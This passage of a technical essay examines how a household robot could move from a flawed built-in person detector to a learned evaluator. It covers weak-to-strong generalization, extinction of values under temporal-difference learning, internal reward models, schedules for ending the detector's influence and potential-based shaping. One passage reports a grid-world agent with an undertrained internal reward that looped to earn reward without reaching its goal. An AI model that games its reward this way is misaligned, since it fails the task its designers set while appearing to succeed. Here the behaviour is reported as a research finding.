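The best evidence on the second step comes from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up better than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced the experiment as a stand-in for people supervising machines more capable than themselves. They measured success as

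share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels.

One of their smaller experiments closely resembles Byrnes's wiring diagram. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labeled photographs. The student was a stronger vision network, frozen after learning its features without labels, with a single trainable layer on top. It reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on the classifier's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered about 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

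On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training objective that encouraged confident predictions, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modeling, where the student predicts which of a chatbot's answers people prefer, it usually recovered only about 10%. Reward modeling is the task most like that of the robot's evaluator, so the language results may overstate how well the evaluator would do.

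When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modeling often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but the researchers could identify the peak only with correct labels. The closing time therefore matters for the teaching weight u(t) as well as for the detector's influence on behavior.

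Later theory explains where the student's advantage comes from. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple model that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw on its own pretraining for the hard ones. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student can surpass its teacher if pretraining has already brought it close enough to a good solution. The student improves at first, then levels off at a limit that depends on the teacher's bias. A robot should therefore already perceive its surroundings well when the detector starts to teach its evaluator.

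The size of the advantage also depends on the kind of error the teacher makes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a well-tuned student's error can always fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows, provided the teacher's errors come mainly from chance variation in its training sample. This is possible only in some settings when the teacher's errors come mainly from systematic bias.

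It helps if the student model and its supervisor make different mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) carried out 180 training runs with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they learned from supervisors that were smaller but had trained for the task. The supervisors themselves averaged 79.2%. The more alike the two models' mistakes were at the start, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the models. Controlling for those differences weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

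If the robot's evaluator uses features from the same image model that serves as its detector, the two will probably share many blind spots. Using a different network may not prevent this, because Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether a label was correct, and gave the student only the labels rated most trustworthy. In one case, the teacher answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the student began at 73.8%. The student reached 74.7% with randomly chosen teacher labels and 80.9% with the most trustworthy ones, almost as high as the 81.2% it reached with correct answers. Across eight such pairings,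 training on the filtered labels gave results that were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

The small network needs correctly labeled examples to train on. These can come from another set of questions in the same format, but the network's judgments become less reliable when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. For the robot, labeled scenes from other homes might be enough, as long as some contain mannequins.

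Li and Cai show why unlabeled experience alone cannot establish whether a detector is a good teacher. They construct two situations with identical scenes, supervisors' labels and resulting students, where only the correct labels differ. A student that learns from the first supervisor ends up better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. More unlabeled data cannot distinguish the two situations, but a limited number of correct labels can. That number depends on how much the unlabeled data leave undecided, not on how many features the student has. A few corrections about mannequins could therefore help the robot more than thousands of additional labels for ordinary scenes.

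## What happens to learned behavior when its reward is switched off?

An evaluator that has learned to distinguish people from mannequins can still lose that ability once the detector stops providing reward. This depends largely on whether the evaluator is a value function or a reward model.

Such a loss is a form of extinction. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food. When the food stops coming, the rat runs less and less. A robot whose value function is trained in the usual way does much the same when its reward is switched off.

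### Why a value function cannot simply take over

The method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each forecast by means of the next one. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam, the commuter expects to need another 25, and can already raise the original estimate toward 50 without waiting to get home. When a learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes the change

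V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression in brackets is δ, the learning signal from Wu and colleagues' system. It is the difference between the old forecast and a better-informed one. The step size α sets how much of that difference each visit corrects, so it measures the value function's plasticity.

Suppose the household robot is standing beside a thirsty person with a glass of water. Handing over the glass earns 1 and ends the task, so V(s′) is 0, and after long training the value of standing there is 1. The designers then switch off the detector, and r drops to 0. With α = 0.1, the next visit changes the value to

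1 + 0.1 × (0 + 0 − 1) = 0.9

Each further visit multiplies it by 0.9 again. After 22 visits the value is 0.9²², or about 0.1.

The loss then spreads backward, since filling the glass in the kitchen has value only because of the state that follows. The values in the table are undiscounted and are for a robot that passes through both states on every delivery.

| Deliveries since the reward stopped | Value beside the person | Value in the kitchen |
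|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 44 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

After the detector's reward is switched off, the robot's learned values will keep it carrying full glasses out of the kitchen for a while, so a short test could make the handover look successful. If carrying water uses energy, the robot will stop before those values reach zero, as soon as the expected reward no longer outweighs the energy used. Fading the detector's reward slowly only postpones this, because the learned values fall as the reward does.

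Extinction is less of a problem if another reward takes over, as when the score of a game replaces an agent's early guidance. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner recommends a similar approach for schools, in which teachers use artificial rewards to build up behavior that will be useful in daily life, then give them up before the preparation is complete. The household robot has no such natural reward to take over. Its designers could freeze the value function, pause its updates whenever the detector gives no signal, or use a learned evaluator as a new source of reward.

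### Freezing the value function

Setting α to 0 stops the loss immediately, and the robot can then choose its actions using the stored values. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a mathematical guarantee for this, using an action-value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. A robot that always picks the action with the highest Q does at least as well as that policy.

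Freezing V instead of Q can leave a task unfinished. In the example, V is highest just before the robot hands over the glass, because no reward remains afterwards. With r gone, a robot that only seeks high-value states would stand beside the person and keep holding the glass. Rewarding the robot for increases in V has the same flaw, because completing the delivery lowers V. Q avoids this problem because its forecast for the action "hand over the glass" includes the reward for doing so.

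Both functions become outdated, however, because they encode predictions about the robot's surroundings and behavior as well as about reward. Suppose the robot spilled every second glass during training, so that a full glass is worth 0.5, while fetching a blanket is worth 0.6. A new gripper later reduces the spills to one in twenty. A full glass should now be worth 0.95, but the frozen value is still 0.5, so the robot keeps fetching blankets. Or the family may start locking the door between the kitchen and the living room. The frozen value of filling a glass would then stay the same no matter how many deliveries failed.

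### Pausing updates while the detector is silent

A less drastic option is to stop updates only when the detector isn't firing, as in the gated person-detector that Byrnes describes. This gate suits a reward model but works badly for a value function, which mainly has to learn about moments that bring no reward themselves.

Nobody is in the kitchen, so the detector doesn't fire there, and a gate that closed whenever the detector didn't fire would prevent the kitchen from ever acquiring a value. The gate would have to distinguish between a detector that is running but detects nobody and one that the designers have switched off. If they switch it off permanently, the gate never opens again and the value function stays frozen.

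### Turning the evaluator into a source of reward

A reward model can keep rewarding the robot after the detector is gone. It scores whether a person has received water, regardless of the route from the kitchen, so it still applies when the family locks the door, and the robot can learn a new route by trial and error. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that slight changes in an environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies or only needs to be extended to new states.

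Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested this idea in a simulated world, with a caregiver in the role of the detector. The learner moved around a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles in random places. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The learner received a penalty of 0.045 for every step forward and a reward of 0.4 from the caregiver whenever it reached the green square, after which a new grid appeared. While the caregiver was giving rewards, even a trip of eight forward steps therefore earned a net reward.

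The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. By then, an ordinary reinforcement learner had become good at reaching the square, but its performance then fell rapidly to zero. The penalty for each step forward probably sped up the collapse, because with no reward left, the best policy was to stay in place.

A second agent used the same learning algorithm but also had a reward model, which learned to predict the caregiver's payment for each action in each state. Most actions earned nothing, so the researchers balanced the training examples to include enough payments. The agent's total reward at each step was

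Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ the caregiver's payment and Rᵢ the reward model's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This is the handover formula with a weight that drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, plus a running cost that never changes.

Averaged over ten runs, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Its reward model persisted because it had learned only from rewards stored while the caregiver was present, and the caregiver's absence produced no new labels. If the agent had recorded a reward of zero for each step after the departure, its reward model would have unlearned the green square too. An engineer who switches off a detector must also distinguish a missing score from a score of zero.

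### How far did the internal reward carry over?

In another experiment, agents spent 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle and then, without the caregiver, another 6,000 in grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much reward the caregiver would have given them in 100 new episodes. The agent with the internal reward scored significantly higher than a copy whose weights stayed frozen after the one-obstacle phase. Its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent that the caregiver continued to reward in the harder grids (p = 0.32). The results were similar on several hand-designed grids, except for one that all the agents had already mastered.

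The frozen copy could not practice in the new grids at all, so this comparison shows that the internal reward was good enough to practice with, but gives little evidence about how well other ways of preserving the learning would have worked. Ten runs may also be too few to detect a small disadvantage compared with the real caregiver. There is still good reason to expect a reward model to carry over better than a policy, because the reward model only has to recognize a successful move, while the policy has to find a whole sequence of moves around the obstacles.

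Another experiment is closer to the household robot because the learner had to help somebody else. A boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square. The learner could pick up the boulder, but the caregiver rewarded the learner only when the second player reached the square. When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, the agent without a reward model stopped helping, while the agent with one kept helping in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add that a caregiver might more naturally reward the learner for moving the boulder. The agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, unless it also inferred the caregiver's purpose.

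The internal reward also needed a lot of training data. Its error on new examples fell about tenfold each time the number of recorded rewards doubled. When the researchers trained it on one twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached fewer green squares. In one example, it moved in loops that earned internal reward without ever reaching the square. This is reward hacking, and it could not have been detected from the internal reward alone. If the tenfold trend held over the whole range, the undertrained model's error was several thousand times larger than with the full data, so this was a severe test.

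These experiments are good evidence that a reward model can prevent extinction, but they do not test whether a handover corrects a detector's mistakes, because the caregiver was always right about the green square. An internal reward trained on the robot's image model would preserve the mistake about mannequins just as reliably.

Some learned rewards also carry over less well than this one. Engineers often infer a reward from an expert's behavior instead of learning it from recorded reward values, and many different rewards can explain the same behavior. Someone watching a robot carry water down a corridor cannot tell whether it is rewarded for delivering the water or for walking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of such methods, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to be right in another,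 even if the two work in nearly the same way. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) finds that rewards from adversarial imitation, in which a network learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, also depend on the learner's policy at the time. Such a reward can become outdated much as a value function does. Learning from recorded reward values avoids much of this ambiguity if they cover enough situations.

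The caregiver experiments seem to have no direct follow-up so far, though later papers address related problems. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trains a language model using its own confidence in its answers as the reward. The method needs no outside teacher, but it depends on finding an internal signal that correlates with good answers. Confidence also doesn't record what a caregiver wanted, so this approach would not preserve what the robot learned about helping.

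*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses unreliable caregivers. Some of its evaluators are sycophantic, meaning they reward whatever the agent already prefers. The agent uses a small number of trustworthy signals to check which evaluators are reliable, and learns its behavior from the plentiful feedback. A household robot could likewise use the family's occasional corrections to decide how much to trust the detector before copying it.

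### Extinction in animals leaves traces

A standard equation for conditioning in animals, which Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, discusses, is the temporal-difference update without a next state:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

Here V is the value of a signal such as a bell, and R is the value of the food that follows it. If the food stops, the bell should lose all its value, just as the robot's final state did.

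In animals, an extinguished response can return, and *The computational nature of memory modification* lists several circumstances in which this happens. Sometimes a delay is enough. The response can also return when the animal encounters the food or shock again without the signal, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the association. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe another case, resurgence, in which an old behavior reappears because the rewards for its replacement have become worse. Extinction therefore seems to be at least partly learning to suppress a response, and *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* notes that this suppression depends on the context.

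Artificial networks can also retain traces of lost associations. In *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), a simulated network quickly lost an association when the expected outcome stopped, but at first relearned it faster than it had originally learned it. A simple table of values would have to relearn the association from near zero. If the robot's network keeps such traces, a test in which it ignores the mannequin does not prove that the old habit is gone. The habit might return when the family stops praising the robot for helping people.

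If the detector had rewarded only half of the robot's deliveries, the value beside the person would have started at about 0.5 and fallen below 0.1 after 16 visits instead of 22. In animals, intermittent rewards tend to make learned responses last longer. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* reports that responses fade faster when the outcome had followed the signal every time. An animal used to gaps may need longer to notice that the outcome has stopped for good, whereas the simple update does not track how regular the rewards were.

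### When a signal becomes a reward

Animals can also come to treat a signal as a reward, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) describes a light that comes on each time a hungry pigeon gets food. The light alone can later reinforce a new behavior, but it quickly loses this effect if the food stops altogether.

A pigeon might work for the light only because it expects food to follow, or it might value the light for its own sake. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that separates these two motives. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the value a cue gains by predicting reward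 can become part of the reward function, so that the animal seeks the cue for its own sake.

This resembles the internal reward in the grid world, except that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating animals that keep encountering them without any innate reward. The cue kept its effect when the sugar water became less valuable, but it might not have kept it indefinitely with no sugar water at all. Similarly, the robot's kitchen kept some of its value because a stored forecast changes only with further experience.

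Responses to signals further removed from food can depend less on the food's appeal. In another experiment that Rigoli reviews, animals learned that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the food lost its appeal, they no longer reacted to the cue but still reacted to the tone.

Skinner thought that some acquired rewards, such as approval and money, eventually work even when the original rewards no longer accompany them. He mentions a miser who would rather starve than part with his savings. He emphasized that such rewards have been paired with many others, so at least one of the underlying needs is usually present. Rigoli reports at best modest experimental support for the idea that this pairing makes them especially powerful.

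### Functional autonomy

An earlier theory also uses the example of the miser. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a careless job, even when it would pay better.

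These cases look like the opposite of extinction, and Allport admits that a simple conditioned reflex dies out without occasional reinforcement, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer brings food. But everyday examples cannot rule out the possibility that other rewards have replaced the original one. The banker may miss the company of other sailors, and the workman may enjoy being known for good work. Behaviorists of the time also proposed that warm weather makes an angler long to go fishing because it accompanied earlier trips. Allport thought such chance associations were too trivial to explain why people actively seek out what interests them.

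Allport's animal evidence is more controlled but covers shorter periods. In one experiment, a researcher twice put an irritating coating on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats still made many of these movements. Allport concedes that the experiment does not show whether the habit was permanent, and a habit that was slowly extinguishing could look the same after a month.

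The psychologist William McDougall objected that if practice turned activities into motives, walking and getting dressed should become ever stronger drives. Allport replied that only unfinished skills become motives. A child learning to walk walks for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love can occupy people for life because nobody ever completes them.

This reply distinguishes Allport's theory from the internal reward in the grid world, which is as large for the thousandth green square as for the first. If Allport is right about people, a robot modeled on them would lose interest in carrying water once it could do it perfectly, but it might stay interested in how the people around it were doing.

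## When should the detector's influence end?

A reward model can keep the robot helping people after the detector is gone, but the robot then depends on what that model has learned, including its mistakes. If the designers lower the detector's weight w(t) too soon, the robot relies on a reward model that is still unreliable, and if they wait too long, it keeps earning reward for serving mannequins. They can tie w to elapsed time, to the robot's success, or to how well the reward model predicts the detector's output.

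### Clock, competence and agreement

The simplest rule is a clock. The weight can fall in a straight line or exponentially:

w(t) = max(0, 1 − t/T)

w(t) = e^(−t/τ)

With T = 30 days, the straight line reaches one half on day 15 and zero on day 30. With τ = 10 days, the exponential leaves 37% of the weight after ten days and 5% after thirty, and it never reaches zero. Even 5% can matter, because it determines the choice between actions that the evaluator scores equally.

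A clock would end the detector's influence regardless of how much the evaluator has learned. If the family spends most of the first month on vacation, the detector still loses its influence on schedule, even though the evaluator has hardly seen anybody. Chicks' hormones also work partly as a clock, but the imprinting window can stay open for a few extra days if no suitable object appears.

A rule based on competence lowers the weight as the robot gets better at its task:

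w(t) = max(0, 1 − p(t)/p*)

Here p is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, and p* is the success rate at which the detector's influence should end. If p* is 0.8, a success rate of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.5. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a system of this type, in which a teacher program adjusts the weights of extra rewards as a student's ability grows. The system improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle. Other methods adjust the weight according to its effect on the true task reward, so they can learn to ignore a harmful signal.

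These methods need a measure of success that doesn't come from the detector, and the household robot has none. If the detector counts the successes, every glass of water delivered to the mannequin raises p. The success rate also measures the robot's policy, not its evaluator. A robot may deliver water skillfully because the detector rewards it, while its evaluator has learned very little. As w then falls, deliveries become less frequent, p drops and w rises again. This restores the detector's influence when the robot needs it, but the cycle can repeat indefinitely if the evaluator never improves.

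A rule based on agreement looks at the evaluator itself. Let d be the share of new scenes on which the evaluator and the detector give different verdicts, and d* a small threshold:

w(t) = 1 while d(t) > d*, and 0 once d(t) ≤ d*

This rule needs no correct labels, and it keeps the detector in place while the evaluator is still guessing. Its weakness is that it favors an evaluator that has learned the detector's mistakes. In the thousand scenes used earlier, the student that took every mannequin for a person agreed with the detector on 902. The 98 disagreements came from the detector's random errors. An evaluator that classified every scene correctly would agree on only 882, because it would also disagree with the detector about the 20 scenes with mannequins. The rule would therefore accept the mistaken student at a stricter threshold than the correct evaluator could meet. A threshold of 5%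 disagreement would exclude both.

### When the evaluator becomes better than the detector

What the designers really want to know is when the evaluator makes fewer mistakes than the detector. Suppose the detector misjudges 15% of scenes and never improves. The evaluator's error after n examples is

b + 1/√n

where b is the part it inherits from the detector and 1/√n is the part that shrinks with experience. The numbers are invented, but errors due to limited data often shrink at about this rate. If b is 0.05, the two errors are equal when 1/√n = 0.10, which happens at n = 100. In general they cross at

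n = 1/(0.15 − b)²

| Examples | Evaluator's error, b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With b = 0.14, the crossing comes only after 10,000 examples, and with b = 0.15 or more it never comes. A fixed schedule that ends the detector's influence after 100 examples would be well timed for b = 0.05 but too early for b = 0.10.

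The agreement rule does worse than that. Assume that the evaluator's own slips, the 1/√n part, all fall on scenes that the detector judges correctly. The two then disagree wherever the evaluator slips and wherever it has corrected the detector:

d = 1/√n + (0.15 − b)

With a threshold of 0.05, the rule transfers control after 400 examples to an evaluator that inherits all the detector's errors. At that point the evaluator's error is 0.20 and the detector's is 0.15, and the evaluator will never be better than the detector. If an evaluator inherits only 0.05 of the detector's error, the rule never transfers control, because d cannot fall below 0.10, even though this evaluator is better than the detector from the hundredth example on.

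Disagreements between the evaluator and the detector are still useful if somebody checks which is right. Only these scenes can show which is more accurate, because when the two agree, both are right or both are wrong. At n = 400 and b = 0.05, they disagree on 15% of scenes, and the evaluator is right in about two thirds of those. If the family labeled 30 disputed scenes, the evaluator would be right on about 20. The designers could lower w once the evaluator was reliably right more often than the detector on such scenes. This check would miss mannequins that both mistake for people, because it covers only scenes where they disagree.

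The switch can be gradual. When the two make partly unrelated mistakes, the average of their scores can be more accurate than either score alone, which is a reason to lower w slowly around the crossing point.

### Evolutionary models of sensitive periods

Animals face a similar timing problem. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) reviews mathematical models of when natural selection favors learning early in life, late in life or not at all. The models concern plasticity, η(t), more directly than the weight of a built-in reward, but they show what a good closing time depends on.

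*An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) gives a typical example. A young animal does not know whether its environment is dangerous or safe. Its development lasts 20 periods. In each period it receives a cue, such as the smell of a predator, and then adds a bit of armor, adds a bit of ornament that attracts mates, or waits. It cannot undo an addition. In the simplest version, each addition that suits the environment raises the animal's reproductive success by one unit, and each unsuitable addition lowers it by one.

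Delay hurts an animal because it can't recover a period spent waiting. If danger is 60% likely, building a bit of armor gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, so even a very uncertain animal does better to build than to wait. If an unsuitable step does twice as much harm, building the same armor yields 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 units on average, and waiting is better.

The cues are imperfect, and the animal combines them by Bayes' theorem:

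odds of danger = initial odds × (q / (1 − q))^(danger cues − safe cues)

where q is the probability that a cue is correct. The initial odds, or prior, reflect the conditions in which the animal's ancestors lived. Starting from even odds, three danger cues in a row with q = 0.75 make danger 96% likely. With q = 0.55, it takes 15 in a row to pass 95%.

To measure plasticity, the researchers simulate identical twins, separate them at a certain age and give them opposite cues from then on. If the twins end up very different, experience could still shape their development at that age.

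When conditions stay the same for life and cues are fairly reliable, plasticity peaks early and then declines, because after a few consistent cues another one can hardly change the animal's estimate. Plasticity can end even sooner if the animal's prior matches the cues. Noisy or missing cues make it last longer, and Frankenhuis and Walasek find the same pattern in real animals. Young zebra finches without a tutor can learn songs for longer, and constant white noise delays the specialization of hearing in rat pups. There is also some evidence about priors. Fruit fly larvae that were attracted to a fruity smell changed their behavior more after unpleasant training with it than larvae that already disliked it.

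In the 2021 model, a late peak evolves only if cues become more reliable with age. For example, an animal's size relative to its rivals predicts its adult fighting ability better as they all approach full size. If cues become less reliable with age, only early windows evolve. Frankenhuis and Walasek also expect later windows when useful cues first appear later in life, or when information becomes more valuable or plasticity reduces fitness less with age.

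Sometimes no window evolves. Suppose nine in ten places are safe and q is only 0.55. An animal would need 11 more danger cues than safe ones before danger became more likely than safety, but over 20 periods in a dangerous place it can expect only two more. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025) find in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* that the best strategy under these conditions is to ignore the cues and build for safety from the start.

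In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) modelled an animal whose surroundings switch between two states, such as plentiful seeds and plentiful fruit, while it is growing. Where plasticity evolved at all, it never fell to zero before adulthood. When changes were frequent, plasticity often peaked near the end of development, because the latest cues best predict the conditions in which the adult will live. But if adulthood was long and one state was more common overall, the animal did best to develop for that state and largely ignore its own experience.

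These results probably overstate the case for staying plastic, because maintaining plasticity carries no penalty in the model. The model also fixes the end of development in advance, so it cannot show whether adults should go on learning. The 2025 model also lets animals undo earlier developmental steps. This ability evolves even where conditions never change, because an animal that is uncertain about its conditions sometimes develops the wrong traits. The benefit is modest, and largest where a few wrong steps do more harm than a few right ones do good.

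The models support keeping a household robot's evaluator open to learning, because families change and the robot may serve them for years. They also suggest another way to end the detector's influence, without a schedule. The prior stays in the animal's calculation but matters less as evidence accumulates. If the robot treated the detector's output as a prior and the family's corrections as cues, the detector would lose influence in the same way, and fastest where corrections were most plentiful. Bahrpeyma describes a reinforcement learning method that works this way, with initial beliefs about the reward that fade as data come in.

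The calculation assumes that each cue brings new information. A robot that treated a hundred camera frames of one mannequin as separate cues would count the same mistake a hundred times and become almost certain that the mannequin was a person.

An engineer who adjusts a robot's window by trial and error, judging by early results, could cut it short before the evaluator becomes useful. The simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) faced a similar risk. Animals lost foraging time while they learned but made better choices afterwards, and the length of the learning period could evolve. When the simulations started from random networks, learning brought no benefit at first, so the period could shrink toward zero. The researchers had to hold it at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations.

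### Guidance that needs no ending

Some tasks have a true reward, but it comes too rarely to learn from, such as a single point for getting out of a maze. Engineers then add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The extra rewards can distort the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

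Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the learner gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

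[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes: every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. After T steps, this leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the task ends, because the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, and it shrinks toward zero if the task goes on forever, because γᵀ does. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

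For the household robot, the image model's score could serve as the potential. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.2 in the hall and 0.9 beside the mannequin. Walking up to the mannequin earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.61. Walking back earns −0.72, or −0.648 after discounting, so the round trip totals −0.038, the same as standing in the hall for two steps. The robot therefore gains nothing from the visit, even though the detector is still wrong about the mannequin.

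Such a reward needs no fading. A designer who fades it anyway has to be careful. Suppose the weight drops from 1 to 0.5 between the robot's arrival and its departure. If the designer simply multiplies each extra reward by the current weight, the trip earns 0.61 − 0.324 = 0.286, while standing still earns about −0.03, so the mannequin is attractive again. The distortion is smaller when the weight falls slowly. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, in which each potential keeps the same weight when it enters the sum and when it leaves:

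γw(k + 1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

where k counts the steps. Both options then come to −0.119.

Leaving the best policy unchanged does not guarantee that the learner finds it quickly. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids while seeing only a small area around them. In one task, the agents had to find the single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance brought no clear improvement and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

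The agents probably died in the lava because of the rule about final states. The potential was zero in the lava and negative everywhere else. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore brought an immediate gain of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal. Over a whole episode, dying gained no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, but an untrained agent responds to single steps. The researchers also tried a bonus that rewarded each move closer to the goal and deducted nothing for moving away, but no agent learned the task in the 20 runs with this bonus.

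An agent can still learn when its potential comes from a very poor detector. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a vision-language model compare pairs of images of a simulated robot arm, and trained a network on its preferences to supply the potential. The arm also earned a true reward whenever the object was in the right place. When the researchers replaced the preferences with ones that were always wrong, the arm learned more slowly at first but still learned to open a door. When they instead added the output of a network trained on the vision-language model's preferences directly to the true reward, it interfered with learning in three of five tasks.

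The door-opening arm recovered because it had a true reward to learn from, which the household robot lacks. If shaping were the robot's only source of reward, its return would be −Φ(s₀) whatever it did, and helping a person would be worth no more than standing in the hall. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose action values start out equal to the potential. The detector therefore supplies only a first guess about value, which experience overwrites. The property that makes this kind of shaping safe also prevents it from installing a lasting value. With no other reward, the guess fades, as the value of a full glass did after the detector's reward stopped.

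The designers could still combine the two approaches by making the learned evaluator's score the main reward and using the detector only as a potential. The detector would lead the robot toward likely people without rewarding it for staying with a mannequin, and the designers would never have to reduce the detector's weight. But the evaluator would have to be reliable from the start, so the designers would instead have to decide when to stop using the detector to train the evaluator.

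## What have experiments with temporary rewards shown?

In most experiments with temporary guidance, the learner, unlike the household robot, also earns a reward that the researchers trust, for example when a drawer in a simulation is really open. A pretrained model guides the learner until it can earn this rare reward by itself. These experiments can show whether early guidance helps and when to remove it, but not that a learner's own evaluator can take over from a flawed detector, because the trusted reward takes over instead.

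### A language reward for pretraining only

Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used a frozen detector much as the proposal suggests. The detector, R3M, was a network trained on first-person videos of people at work. It scores how well a sentence explains the change between the first image of an episode and the current one. Over recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, the score fluctuated instead of rising smoothly. The researchers concluded that R3M was unlikely to produce stable behavior as a task reward, and used it only for pretraining, where mistakes matter less.

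During pretraining, a simulated robot arm practiced on tables with random objects and received a new instruction in each episode, such as picking up a mug. Its reward was

0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × R3M score

where novelty was high when the arm's internal models disagreed about what would happen next. Then both terms disappeared, and the arm learned one particular task from a reward that the researchers had written using the simulator's exact data. With three runs per method, the pretrained arm consistently learned faster than one that started from scratch. It did as well as or better than an arm pretrained on novelty alone.

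The arm kept its skills, but the researchers retrained the output layer of its value function on the new reward.

In one test, the team replaced the instructions with lines from Shakespeare, which no robot arm can carry out. The arm then learned to pick up a cup about as well as it did after sensible instructions, but the Shakespeare version did much worse when the novelty term was included. Some of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from trying many different things, whether or not the detector recognizes them correctly. A household robot might explore better after pretraining without having learned anything about what counts as helping.

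### Guidance that fades with competence

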